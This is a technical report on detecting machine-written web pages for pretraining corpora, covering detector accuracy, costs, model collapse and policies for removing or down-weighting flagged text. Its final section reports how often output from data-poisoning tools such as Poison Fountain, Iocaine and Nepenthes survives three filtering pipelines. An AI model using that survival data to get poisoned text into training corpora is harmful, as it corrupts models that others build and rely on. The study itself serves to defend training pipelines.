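Suppose that at one position both models give "the" a probability of 1/2, and "a" and "this" 1/4 each. Model A's surprisal is 0.69 for "the" and 1.39 for either of the others, so its weighted average is 1.04. The ratio of surprisal to this average is 0.67 if the text continues with "the" and 1.33 if it continues with "this". Text that repeatedly continues with the most likely word gets a low score, which suggests that a language model wrote it. An unusual subject tends to raise both the surprisal and the average, so it affects the ratio less than it affects the surprisal alone.

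Binoculars usually uses Falcon-7B and a version of it tuned to follow instructions. One common threshold is 0.902, and the detector treats texts that score below it as machine-written. It can mistake famous human texts for machine-written ones because language models have memorised them. For example, a Binoculars-based system built by He and Govindan flagged a website that hosts the Bible.

### How Open Pangram gives a graded score

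Supervised classifiers learn from labelled examples. Open Pangram, the main detector in Visokay and colleagues' study, comes from work that Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) describe in *EditLens*. Three of the four authors work at Pangram Labs, which sells a commercial detector. They trained their models to estimate how much a language model had changed a text:

1. They collected human reviews, stories, news articles and educational web pages from before the release of large language models in 2022.
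2. They had three language models write a counterpart to each text, and edit the originals according to 303 different instructions, such as "Make it more descriptive".
3. They measured how far each edit had moved the text from the original, using the distance between the two versions' embeddings. They treated very small distances as human writing.
4. They trained a language model to predict this distance from the edited version alone.

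The last step makes the method usable on a crawl, where nobody has the original text. To check whether the distance reflects the amount of machine editing, the team asked three people which of two edited versions of a text contained more of it. The distance agreed moderately well with their choices.

The result is a score from 0 to 1. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, 0.16 to 0.63 as edited and anything higher as generated. A classifier can learn from differences in word frequency. In the same paper, "notably" was 27 times as common in model-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" was 21 times as common.

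### Accuracy on benchmarks

Thai and colleagues' best model correctly classified 90.2% of test texts as human, edited or generated. GPTZero, a commercial detector, classified 74.7% correctly and Binoculars 48.5%, although Binoculars was designed to choose between two categories. These results don't carry over directly to Open Pangram, which has 3 billion parameters, while the best model has 24 billion. The test texts were also much like the training data. The best model's F1 score fell from 90.4% to 85.0% on text from a language model that was not represented in its training data, and to 86.6% on emails, which were also absent from that data.

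Visokay and colleagues therefore excluded those test texts when they estimated Open Pangram's sensitivity. They used other collections, including a large English benchmark called RAID and a multilingual benchmark. For English, the table shows sensitivity to fully machine-written text.

| Detector | Sensitivity, English (RAID) | Sensitivity, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram | 72.0% | 36.3% |
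| Binoculars | 72.7% | 15.1% |
| Pangram 4 (commercial) | about 87% | 70.8% |

The 87% follows from how often Pangram 4 and Open Pangram agreed. Open Pangram's low figure for other languages reflects a weakness in that detector, since Pangram 4 detected about twice as many of the same texts. Both collections consist largely of output from 2023 models, so neither shows how well detectors work on text from current models.

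*DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers eight languages and four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At thresholds meant to give 1% false positives, the best of the trained classifiers averaged an F1 score of 91.3% across eight kinds of test, while Binoculars averaged 54.2%. The classifier could learn from the benchmark's own training texts, but a corpus builder would not have comparable texts for the whole web.

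Results also vary with the model that wrote the text. Geng and Poibeau cite a 2024 benchmark on which Binoculars reached an AUROC of 55% for text from Claude, compared with at least 88% for several other models. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one, so guessing would score 50%.

Detectors vary widely in accuracy. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, reports that Pangram's commercial detector had near-zero error rates, while open-source detectors flagged up to 78% of human text as machine-generated.

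### Accuracy on real pages

Web pages are messier than benchmark texts. Both open detectors used English thresholds that allowed a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text, but they wrongly flagged more than 1% of Visokay and colleagues' Common Crawl pages from before 2022.

| Pages from before 2022 | Wrongly flagged by Open Pangram | Wrongly flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
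| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| English only, 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English only, .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English only, .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English only, most central domains | 7.9% | 3.8% |

Binoculars makes most of its mistakes on short pages, where it has few tokens to average, while Open Pangram's mistakes are most common on long pages and bilingual pages. Open Pangram's mistakes also cluster on particular sites, which suggests that its scores often depend on a site's template instead of its prose. A builder who deleted every page it flagged would therefore lose some human-written sites almost entirely.

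The commercial Pangram 4 did far better, flagging 2 of 20,100 old pages, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. This also supports treating Open Pangram's flags on old pages as errors, because Pangram 4 would probably have flagged early machine-written text too. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* reports that Pangram's own estimate of the false positive rate for English is lower, at 0.0041% of a million samples from FineWeb. That rate would produce about one mistake in 20,100 pages, so the two results are compatible.

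A builder limited to open detectors could require both to flag a page. Their mistakes on human text are almost independent, and this rule flagged only 0.3% of the old pages that contained English. It caught 58% of the machine-written texts from RAID, compared with about 72% for either detector alone.

Sensitivity on real pages is less certain. Visokay and colleagues' statistical model of the crawl suggests that Binoculars flags machine-written web pages hardly more often than human-written ones. If so, its 72.7% on RAID is a poor guide to its sensitivity on the current web, and adding it to Open Pangram would remove correct flags along with false ones.

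Detectors also make mistakes on unfamiliar genres. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports on a detector for Russian text. When its training data left out text written for search engines, the detector wrongly flagged 31% of human texts of that kind. The sample was small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 40%. In comparable tests that instead left out text from one company's language models, it wrongly flagged about 3% of human texts. Much of the web is marketing copy, so a builder should check how a detector handles it before relying on an average.

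Translated text is also hard to classify. Pangram noticed that version 3.3 of its detector produced slightly more false positives on human text that had gone through Google Translate. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations and lists of references outside the detector's scope. It's also unclear how a detector should label a page that a person wrote and a machine translated.

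### Edited, short and rewritten text

Many pages mix human and machine writing. Open Pangram flagged 94.2% of English essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a current language model, while Binoculars flagged 34.1%. Both rates depend on how much the model contributed. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the texts that were more than three-quarters machine-written. The Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of those that were less than a quarter machine-written. Whether texts with so little machine writing should be flagged depends on what the corpus builder wants to remove.

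Commercial detectors often have a "mixed" label for text they judge to be partly machine-written, and counting it as a flag changes their error rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled a human essay "AI". GPTZero's share of wrongly flagged human essays rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts also counted as flags. Pangram's share also rose sharply when "mixed" labels counted. In its own comparison of detectors, the research group Epoch AI instead counts a "mixed" verdict on a fully machine-written passage as a miss. Published error rates are hard to compare unless the studies treat this label the same way.

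A single score for the whole page also doesn't show where a model edited it. A page with one rewritten paragraph can get the same overall score as a page with light corrections throughout. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a detector that scores each word, then separately estimates how much of the text a model edited and how heavily it edited those parts. The word scores would let a corpus builder drop the rewritten paragraph and keep the rest. MixDetect's overall scores have correlations above 0.9 with the EditLens scores.

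All of these methods need enough text. In one test that He and Govindan cite, Binoculars missed 4% of 256-token machine-written passages and 20% of 128-token ones. Open Pangram requires at least 50 words. Detectors are therefore of little use for checking individual comments or short reviews, even when the page containing them is long enough to score.

Rewriting lowers accuracy as well. Wu and colleagues report the following F1 scores for Binoculars at a threshold meant to give 1% false positives:

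| Test | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary machine-written and human text | 59.8% |
| Paraphrased text | 41.1% |
| Text with small errors or other noise added | 36.2% |

A detector that flagged nothing would score about 33% on a balanced set, so Binoculars is close to useless on noisy text at this threshold. The trained classifiers are more robust overall, although Wu and colleagues find that noise sharply reduces their accuracy too. When experts revised machine-written texts, the EditLens score fell in 89% of cases, by an average of 0.33. Part of this drop is appropriate, since the revised texts contain more human work.

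### The theoretical limit, and the reply

Better detectors may solve some of these problems, but *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) shows that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine-written text limits what any detector can achieve. TV is the largest possible gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

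The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Its sensitivity can therefore exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV, whatever the threshold. This also limits AUROC, which is the area under the curve of sensitivity plotted against the false-positive rate:

1. The curve can't rise above the line "false-positive rate + TV", and it can't rise above 1.
2. The line reaches 1 when the false-positive rate is 1 − TV. Up to that point, its average height is (1 + TV)/2, so the area beneath it is (1 + TV)(1 − TV)/2.
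3. The remaining strip has width TV and height 1, so its area is TV.
4. Adding the two areas gives AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine-written text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine-written ones. The same formula gives a minimum TV from a measured AUROC. Open Pangram's AUROC on RAID was 0.939, so the TV between the human and machine-written texts there must be at least 0.65.

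The standard reply is that detectors can use larger samples of text as language models come to write more like people. Geng and Poibeau quote a 2024 paper by Chakraborty and colleagues, which argues that detection remains possible unless human and machine-generated text are completely indistinguishable.

A weak detector can classify whole sites more accurately than single pages. Suppose it flags 60% of machine-written pages and 40% of human-written ones, and a corpus builder flags a site if the detector flags more than half of the pages it reads there. With 15 pages per site, the builder would flag 79% of machine-written sites and 21% of human-written ones. With 101 pages, the figures would be about 98% and 2%. These figures assume that one author or model wrote every page on a site, and that the detector's mistakes on different pages are unrelated. The second assumption often fails on the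 web. If a detector reacts to a site's template, it will make the same mistake on every page, and reading more pages won't help.

### Judging whole sites

He and Govindan apply the same idea in DeGenTWeb, their system for finding sites that consist mostly of machine-written prose. It extracts the main text from a site's pages, keeps English pages with at least 200 tokens, and discards those that fail Dolma's rules or share most of their content with other pages on the site. It then runs Binoculars on 15 of the remaining pages. A simple classifier uses nine evenly spaced percentiles of the 15 scores to predict whether the site is mostly machine-written.

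The team tested this on 10,000 sites from 2014 and 1,172 copies of such sites in which a language model had replaced the main text of every page. They repeated each test 30 times and reported an error rate that 90% of the runs stayed at or below. With one page per site, the system wrongly flagged 0.70% of human sites and missed 15.2% of machine-written ones. With 15 pages, these rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. The choice of pages mattered as much as their number:

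| Pages allowed | Human sites wrongly flagged | Machine-written sites missed |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| At least 200 tokens | 0.82% | 6.0% |
| Also pass Dolma's rules | 0.22% | 1.4% |
| Also mostly free of repeated text | 0.12% | 1.5% |

The last step addresses the template problem and roughly halves the false positives. The system also handles light machine editing well, wrongly flagging at most 3 of 328 sites whose human-written text a model had only polished.

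Good results on prepared test sets can be misleading. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system that classified all 120 of its test sites correctly but wrongly flagged 16 of 1,315 real sites (1.22%) from before ChatGPT. The newer version's lower false positive rate is more trustworthy because it was measured on a much larger set of real sites.

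The main drawback of judging whole sites is that most have too few suitable pages. He and Govindan sampled about 1.3 million sites from Common Crawl, and only 9% had the 15 suitable pages needed for a verdict. Sites can also change over time. Among 34,172 sites with enough pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, 14% had later pages that looked clearly more machine-written than the earlier ones, compared with about 1% expected by chance. A single verdict for such a site is wrong for many of its pages, so a corpus builder would do better to judge old and new pages separately. The method also can't detect a few machine-written comments planted on an otherwise human-written site.

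### Newer models

Reading more pages helps only if the detector can still tell machine-written text from human text. In September 2026, the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder. When He and Govindan generated 67 sites with the new version, DeGenTWeb recognised none of them as machine-written. The typical page had a Binoculars score of 0.97, well within the human range, compared with 0.86 for sites from the 2025 version.

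The team then made seven sites with each of nine models from 2026. DeGenTWeb missed every site written by Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5 and three of OpenAI's models (GPT-5.5 and the Sol versions of GPT-6 and GPT-6.1), and most of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It missed between none and 29% of the sites from each of the other three models. Seven sites per model is a small sample. Replacing Binoculars with the best of the other open detectors still left 43% of the new Wix sites undetected.

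Pangram's commercial detector, in contrast, recognised all the new Wix sites. It also classified 660 Wix blog posts and 660 pages from 2014 without a mistake. The total variation distance between these two sets must therefore be close to 1, so the theoretical limit on detection doesn't explain why Binoculars failed. But the test was fairly easy, because blog posts from 2026 differ from pages from 2014 in much more than who wrote them. A harder test would compare machine-written pages with human pages of the same kind and date.

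Trained detectors also need regular updates. Pangram (2026) reports that version 3.3 is better at detecting text from the latest models, including Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and produces fewer false positives on non-native English. The open version that Visokay and colleagues used was trained on text from models released in 2025 or earlier. Builders should measure its sensitivity to current models before relying on it.

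### What it would cost

Open Pangram processed 30.1 texts a second in Visokay and colleagues' study. The table applies that speed to Olmo 3's web pages at three stages of filtering.

| Pages to check | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 38.7 billion, after the rules | 41 years | 15 days |
| 9.7 billion, after deduplication | 10 years | 4 days |
| 3.15 billion, in the final mix | 3.3 years | 29 hours |

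It makes sense to run the detector late, after steps that need less compute have removed most of the pages. Binoculars processed only 10.6 texts a second, so each stage would take almost three times as long.

Detectors differ far more in price than in speed. Classifying 100,000 sites with Binoculars cost He and Govindan about $300, and they estimate that Pangram's commercial detector would cost more than $100,000. With 15 pages per site, that is about 0.02 cents a page for Binoculars and 7 cents for Pangram. At those rates, checking 9.7 billion pages would cost about $1.9 million with Binoculars and roughly $650 million with Pangram, before any bulk discount.

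Judging each site from a sample of its pages would be much cheaper. Wettig and colleagues counted about 14.7 million sites in their sample of Common Crawl. Checking 15 pages from each would cost about $44,000 with Binoculars, or at least $15 million with the commercial detector. The actual cost would be lower because many of the sites would have too few suitable pages.

A builder could also run Open Pangram on every page and send only the flagged pages to the commercial detector. On RAID, the commercial detector confirmed 96% of Open Pangram's correct flags, so the pair would catch 69% of the machine-written texts. On the old web pages, it rejected all of Open Pangram's false flags. The pair would still miss any machine-written page that Open Pangram did not flag.

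A large developer could afford these costs, but they are much higher than the $11,300 that the Allen Institute for AI spent on Olmo 3's rule-based filtering. Olmo 3's documented web pipeline doesn't include an AI-text detector, and commercial developers often publish too little about their pipelines for readers to tell whether they use one.

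## Deciding whether to remove, down-weight or keep flagged text

Once a detector has flagged pages, the builder can delete them, use them less, or keep them. Deleting them makes sense only if machine-written text harms training more than losing the wrongly flagged human pages would. The evidence for that harm is mixed, and the harm depends heavily on how much human text stays in the training data.

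### Model collapse

The main worry is model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two stages. In the early stage, models lose rare content. In the late stage, their output varies little and barely resembles the original text.

Chance alone can cause the early stage of model collapse. Suppose one page in a million describes a rare dialect, and a model has learned this share perfectly. If the model generates a million pages, the probability that none of them describes the dialect is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on those pages can't learn about the dialect, and neither can later models trained only on its output. Real models also add errors.

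To test this on language models, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on other articles from 115 to 34. The model then read each 64-token block of the training text and wrote the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance fell only slightly when the team kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation.

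Their models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence of words and probably made the collapse worse. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) ran a similar experiment with two other small models and several ways of choosing words. The table gives perplexity for the model trained on human text and for the model nine generations later.

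| How the model chose tokens | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 29 to 78 | 13 to 89 |
| At random, according to the model's probabilities | 29 to 59 | 13 to 15 |
| At random among the 50 most likely | 29 to 48 | 13 to 19 |

Beam search is rare in open-ended writing, so the other two rows are more relevant to web text. But even in those rows, the models were trained only on the previous model's continuations, which no developer would do on purpose.

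### Adding machine-written text instead of replacing human text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that new text on the web usually adds to older text rather than replacing it. They trained series of models with 9 million to 126 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new set of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the next model trained only on the new stories. In the other, it trained on the original stories and everything generated since.

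With replacement, the smallest model's loss rose from 1.82 to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. With accumulation, it fell to 1.74 by the fourth. Part of this difference arises because accumulation gives later models more text. When the team replaced the stories but let the collection grow just as fast, the loss still rose to 2.18, so keeping the original text did help. (The "original" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which makes this a test of repeated training more than of human writing.)

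The team also proved a version of this result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If the first model's expected squared error is *E*, the error after *n* generations is:

- with replacement, *E* × *n*
- with replacement by a growing dataset, *E* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)
- with accumulation, *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

Under accumulation, the data added in generation *i* make up 1/*i* of the total, so their random errors shift the fitted model by 1/*i* as much and add 1/*i*² as much squared error. After ten generations, the three totals are 10*E*, 2.9*E* and 1.55*E*. The last total, for accumulation, stays below 1.65*E* however many generations follow.

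Builders who combine old and new crawls are much closer to accumulation than to replacement. But a limit of 1.64 still allows the error to grow by almost two thirds, and in the team's experiments with images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline without stopping it. Details such as glasses became rarer. Drayson and colleagues also found that including text from earlier generations made little difference when they limited the size of the training set. A builder who discards most of the old pages, or gives new ones much more weight, moves back towards replacement.

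### What later studies add

Later papers still disagree about how harmful small amounts of machine-written text are. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% can cause it. *Position* (2026), which is about the risks to communities with little text online, calls the most catastrophic results "often an artefact" of experiments that replace all the data.

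Part of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a series of models as collapsing if their error keeps growing. The 0.1% result is about a point where more data stops improving a model. A model could stop improving without its error growing, so the two results don't contradict each other. For a builder, reaching that point would mean wasted data and compute, which is a real problem but a much smaller one than a useless model.

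The largest experiment suggests that the kind of machine-written text in a corpus matters more than whether there is any. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. It compared unfiltered web text with two kinds of text from a 7-billion-parameter model: rewritten web pages, and new "textbooks" written from outlines.

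At larger data budgets, a mixture of one third machine-rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Rewritten pages alone were no better than web text. With machine-written textbooks, a one-third share helped after about 20 billion tokens, but a two-thirds share was worse than web text alone. High shares of machine-written text also worked less well for larger models.

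Much of the machine-written text on the web probably resembles the textbooks more than the rewritten pages, because someone gave a model a topic and the model wrote the text. If so, these results suggest that the 32.8% of English-only pages estimated to contain machine-written text is not yet a disaster, but that a much higher share could be harmful. The comparison is loose because the study covers only one generation of training, and its textbooks are meant to be accurate and educational, while pages written to attract search traffic may not be.

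### Machine-written text that builders add on purpose

Many builders now add machine-written text themselves. About 1.9 trillion of Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens, or 30%, are synthetic. Su and colleagues made them as follows:

1. They took the pages that their quality classifiers rated lowest and highest, and left out the middle because of limited time and computing power.
2. They cut each page into short segments, because the model tended to drop details from longer ones.
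3. A 12-billion-parameter model rewrote the low-rated pages in the style of Wikipedia, to remove errors and clutter. This gave 336 billion tokens.
4. The same model turned the high-rated pages into five other forms, including summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. This gave 1.5 trillion tokens.
5. Software then removed incomplete results, outputs under 50 tokens, and openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:".

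The last step checks the form of the output and would not catch a wrong date. The main protection against errors is that the model works from a given page and is told to keep its facts and numbers. The builder also knows which page each passage came from, which model wrote it and how much generated text there is, and can remove all of that text if it turns out to be harmful. None of this is true of a machine-written page that a crawler finds.

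Knowing where machine-generated text came from also makes its faults easier to find. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) asked several small models to turn web pages into mathematical problems. One of them, Qwen 3, began 7,619 of 10,000 outputs with "Problem:". Another, SmolLM2, followed instructions less reliably but wrote more varied text, and models trained on its output did better. A builder who sees this can switch models or change the prompt. The same pattern would be harder to spot on the web, where it would be spread over thousands of unrelated sites.

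Their results also show that original web text still helps. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained half on original web pages and half on pages rewritten as tutorials averaged 14.3 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 12.3 for one trained on tutorials alone. The original text mainly helped with common sense and ordinary language. In a separate test, any synthetic share from 10% to 90% beat the best set of ordinary web text, and shares of 60% to 80% did best.

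That is at least twice the 30% or so that Kang and colleagues recommend for rewritten text. Some of the gap probably comes from how the two groups measured results. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which resemble the questions and tables in their synthetic data. A builder can't tell from either result how much unknown machine-written text is safe.

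### FineWeb's check for chatbot wording

Hugging Face's work on FineWeb provides some direct evidence about text that builders did not choose. While building the dataset, the team trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each crawl and found that some of the latest crawls gave unusually good results. The team wondered whether chatbot text was the reason, so it counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model".

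Hugging Face counted words and phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", in successive web crawls. Their frequency stayed about the same until the crawl from spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. The models trained on these crawls did not get worse, so Hugging Face concluded that the synthetic text does not seem to do drastic harm and might even help. People also write "delve", and much machine-written text contains none of these phrases, so the count can indicate that synthetic text is increasing but can't measure how much there is.

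The crawls in this test end in early 2024. About 10% of English-only pages contained machine-written text by then, based on growth rates estimated by Visokay and colleagues, which is less than a third of the share in August 2026. Hugging Face's models were also small, and each was trained on only 27 billion tokens. The test is good evidence that a modest amount of machine-written text is harmless in small models, but it doesn't show whether the amount in current crawls is harmless, or whether larger models are affected.

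### Resampling with a detector's scores

Drayson and colleagues tested a way to use a detector without deleting everything it flags. Their detector is a version of ModernBERT, a small language model, trained on human text and the output of 27 language models. It correctly classified 94.8% of texts of familiar kinds, but only 86.1% when tested on new subjects and text from GPT-4, whose output was not in its training data.

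The detector gives each text a probability *q* of being machine-written. The method then draws a new training set at random, with texts that look human more likely to appear:

weight of a text = (1 − *q*)^*b* / the sum of (1 − *q*)^*b* over all texts

The exponent *b*, which is at least 1, makes the preference stronger. The new set is 1.5 times as large as the old one, and no text can appear more than 10 times. Suppose *b* is 2 and the pool has equal numbers of texts with *q* values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Each text with a *q* of 0.1 would appear 3.4 times on average, each with a *q* of 0.5 about once, and only about 4% of those with a *q* of 0.9 would appear at all.

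The team repeatedly trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million) on a mixture of Wikipedia text and continuations from the previous generation of the model. They tested each model with two ways of choosing tokens, one of which had caused severe collapse. The table shows how resampling changed the final model's perplexity (lower is better) compared with training on the whole mixture.

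| Model and choice of tokens | One third human text | Half human text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 50 most likely | −7.3% | −4.5% |
| GPT-2, all tokens | −7.4% | −25.7% |
| SmolLM2, 50 most likely | −3.6% | −2.5% |
| SmolLM2, slightly favouring likely tokens | −3.1% | −1.5% |

Resampling helped in every case, though most of the gains were small and some other measures got worse. In the last row, for instance, the model's writing became 10% to 13% less similar to human text. When half the text was human-written, resampling also gave better perplexity than a perfect detector that removed all machine-written text. This suggests that some of the machine-written text was useful, but the larger training set may also have helped by giving the resampled models more training steps.

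The experiment is encouraging, but its conditions were far from those of a real pipeline. It used two small, already pretrained models, one source of human text, and machine-written text from the same two models. On the web, the detector would have to classify thousands of kinds of page and text from much more capable models. No one has published a similar test of pretraining from scratch on a web crawl.

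### One million pages

Results on real pages depend heavily on the detector's mistakes. The table shows what would happen if a builder deleted everything Open Pangram flags in a million English-only pages and in a million pages that mix English with another language. It uses Visokay and colleagues' estimates for August 2026 and their figures for the detector's performance, which are 72% sensitivity and false-positive rates of 4.5% on English-only pages and 28.5% on bilingual ones.

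| | English-only | Bilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written pages at the start | 328,000 | 202,000 |
| Human pages at the start | 672,000 | 798,000 |
| Machine-written pages deleted | 236,160 | 145,440 |
| Human pages deleted | 30,240 | 227,430 |
| Precision | 89% | 39% |
| Machine-written share afterwards | 12.5% | 9.0% |

On English-only pages, deleting flagged text removes 7.8 machine-written pages for every human page lost. That is worthwhile unless a human page is worth about eight times as much as the removal of a machine-written one. On bilingual pages, deletion loses about 1.6 human pages for every machine-written page removed. It is worthwhile there only if removing one machine-written page helps more than losing 1.6 human pages hurts, and nothing in the research on model collapse suggests that it does.

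These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The benchmark sensitivity of 72% holds for all machine-written pages, including edited and bilingual ones. On the English test sets that Visokay and colleagues used, it ranged from 66% to 100%. At 50%, the share on English-only pages would fall only to 20.4%, with the same loss of human pages.
- The false-positive rates from old snapshots still hold.
- The starting shares are right. They depend mainly on the same detector, so an error in its assumed accuracy would affect both the starting share and the result.
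- Every page counts equally, whatever its length.

For pages without English, the main problem is that the detector catches only 36.3% of the machine-written ones. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written pages, the rate its threshold was set to achieve, deleting the flagged pages would lower the machine-written share only from 17.0% to 11.6%.

### Removing flagged pages

Deleting flagged text lowers the machine-written share of the corpus the most, and it is the simplest policy to carry out and describe. It also shrinks the corpus, which saves compute. It is the best choice for text that could do damage in very small amounts, such as targeted poison, if the builder can recognise it.

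Deletion makes a detector's mistakes permanent. Those mistakes can also be unevenly spread, since Open Pangram's false flags cluster on particular sites. *Position* adds that detectors may be biased against uncommon uses of language, so deletion could remove the rare human text that a builder worried about model collapse most wants to keep.

### Using flagged pages less

A builder can down-weight flagged text by including a random fraction of the flagged pages or, since many pipelines already repeat good pages, by including the flagged ones only once. This table applies both methods to the same two million pages.

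| Treatment of flagged pages | Machine-written share, English-only | Machine-written share, bilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 32.8% | 20.2% |
| Use flagged pages once, all others twice | 24.2% | 15.9% |
| Keep a random quarter | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Delete all | 12.5% | 9.0% |

Keeping a quarter of the flagged pages loses as many human pages for every machine-written page removed as deleting them all does. But a wrongly flagged site keeps about a quarter of its pages, so the model can still learn something from it. Repeating the unflagged pages loses nothing, but it lowers the machine-written share much less and takes more training. Weighting pages by the detector's actual score, as in Drayson and colleagues' method, would use the information better than any of these fixed rules, provided the scores are reliable for the kind of page being weighted.

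The case for keeping text is stronger for builders with a lot of compute. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models repeatedly on small samples of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of those samples. After enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text. Many also benefited from extra pages with their words in random order, presumably because related words still appeared together.

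For the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, they project that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text only at about 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They therefore still expect filtering to matter when compute is limited. Their pages predate 2023, and they say it is unclear whether AI-generated text will be harmful, though they do expect harm from enough false statements in otherwise normal text. Their result is better evidence for keeping clumsy or odd pages than for keeping fluent pages that may be wrong.

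Another option is to repair the page. *ReScraper* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model that keeps, trims, deletes or rewrites each page. Models trained on its output scored 3.8% to 4.7% higher than those trained on the next-best version of the same crawl. *RePro* (2025) notes that some earlier systems allow only conservative edits, such as deletions, to avoid the risk of collapse. These tools edit pages based on quality, not authorship. They could remove a machine-written paragraph that is mostly filler, but a flagged page they rewrite would still be machine-written.

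### Separate thresholds by language and source

The worked example uses one threshold for all pages with English, which is why it does so badly on bilingual ones. A builder could raise the threshold for bilingual pages until the detector flags only 4.5% of old ones. The detector would then catch fewer machine-written pages, but even if its sensitivity dropped to 50%, deletion would remove 35,910 human pages instead of 227,430, and the machine-written share would still fall to 11.7%. This is much better than removing 191,520 more human pages to bring the share down to 9.0%.

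Switching to the Binoculars detector might work even better. It wrongly flagged only 2.8% of old bilingual pages, and its sensitivity on the same benchmark is about 73%, which would give it a precision of 87%. The doubts about how well it recognises current web text also apply here, so a builder should first test it on recent bilingual pages.

Thresholds can also differ by source. If Open Pangram's error rates on old English-only pages hold for each source, about a third of the pages deleted from .edu sites would be human-written, compared with about 15% on .com. The machine-written share on .edu is 6.1%, which is lower than the share left after deletion on English-only pages in general, so there is little reason to delete .edu pages to prevent model collapse. A stricter policy makes more sense on .com.

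Old snapshots make it fairly easy to set a false-positive rate for each group. Measuring sensitivity is harder, because it takes recent machine-written examples from each group, and for many languages no one has collected them.

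## Testing the pipeline against text meant to mislead a model

Corpus builders can only delete or down-weight pages that a detection tool has flagged, and all of their tools may miss text meant to mislead a model. To measure how much of this text reaches the corpus, they have to send known examples through the whole pipeline and count how many remain. Two studies from 2026 did this, one with the output of tools that activists already run and the other with text planted in readers' comments.

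### Output from deployed tools

Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's backers, who want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain. They counted 968 as text and 1,003 as code, and set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable. They also made 2,000 pages with the Iocaine tarpit and 4,000 with the Nepenthes generator, half of them based on old books and half on web text.

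For comparison, the team took 1,904 raw pages from Common Crawl's 2026 snapshots, 2,000 pages from FineWeb, and 2,000 pieces of real technical documentation about as long as Poison Fountain's text. It then ran everything through its own reproductions of three public pipelines. The table shows survival rates.

| Collection | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
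| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes, based on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, based on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Raw crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw crawl, pages that pass the language filter | 33.2% | 46.8% | under 1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

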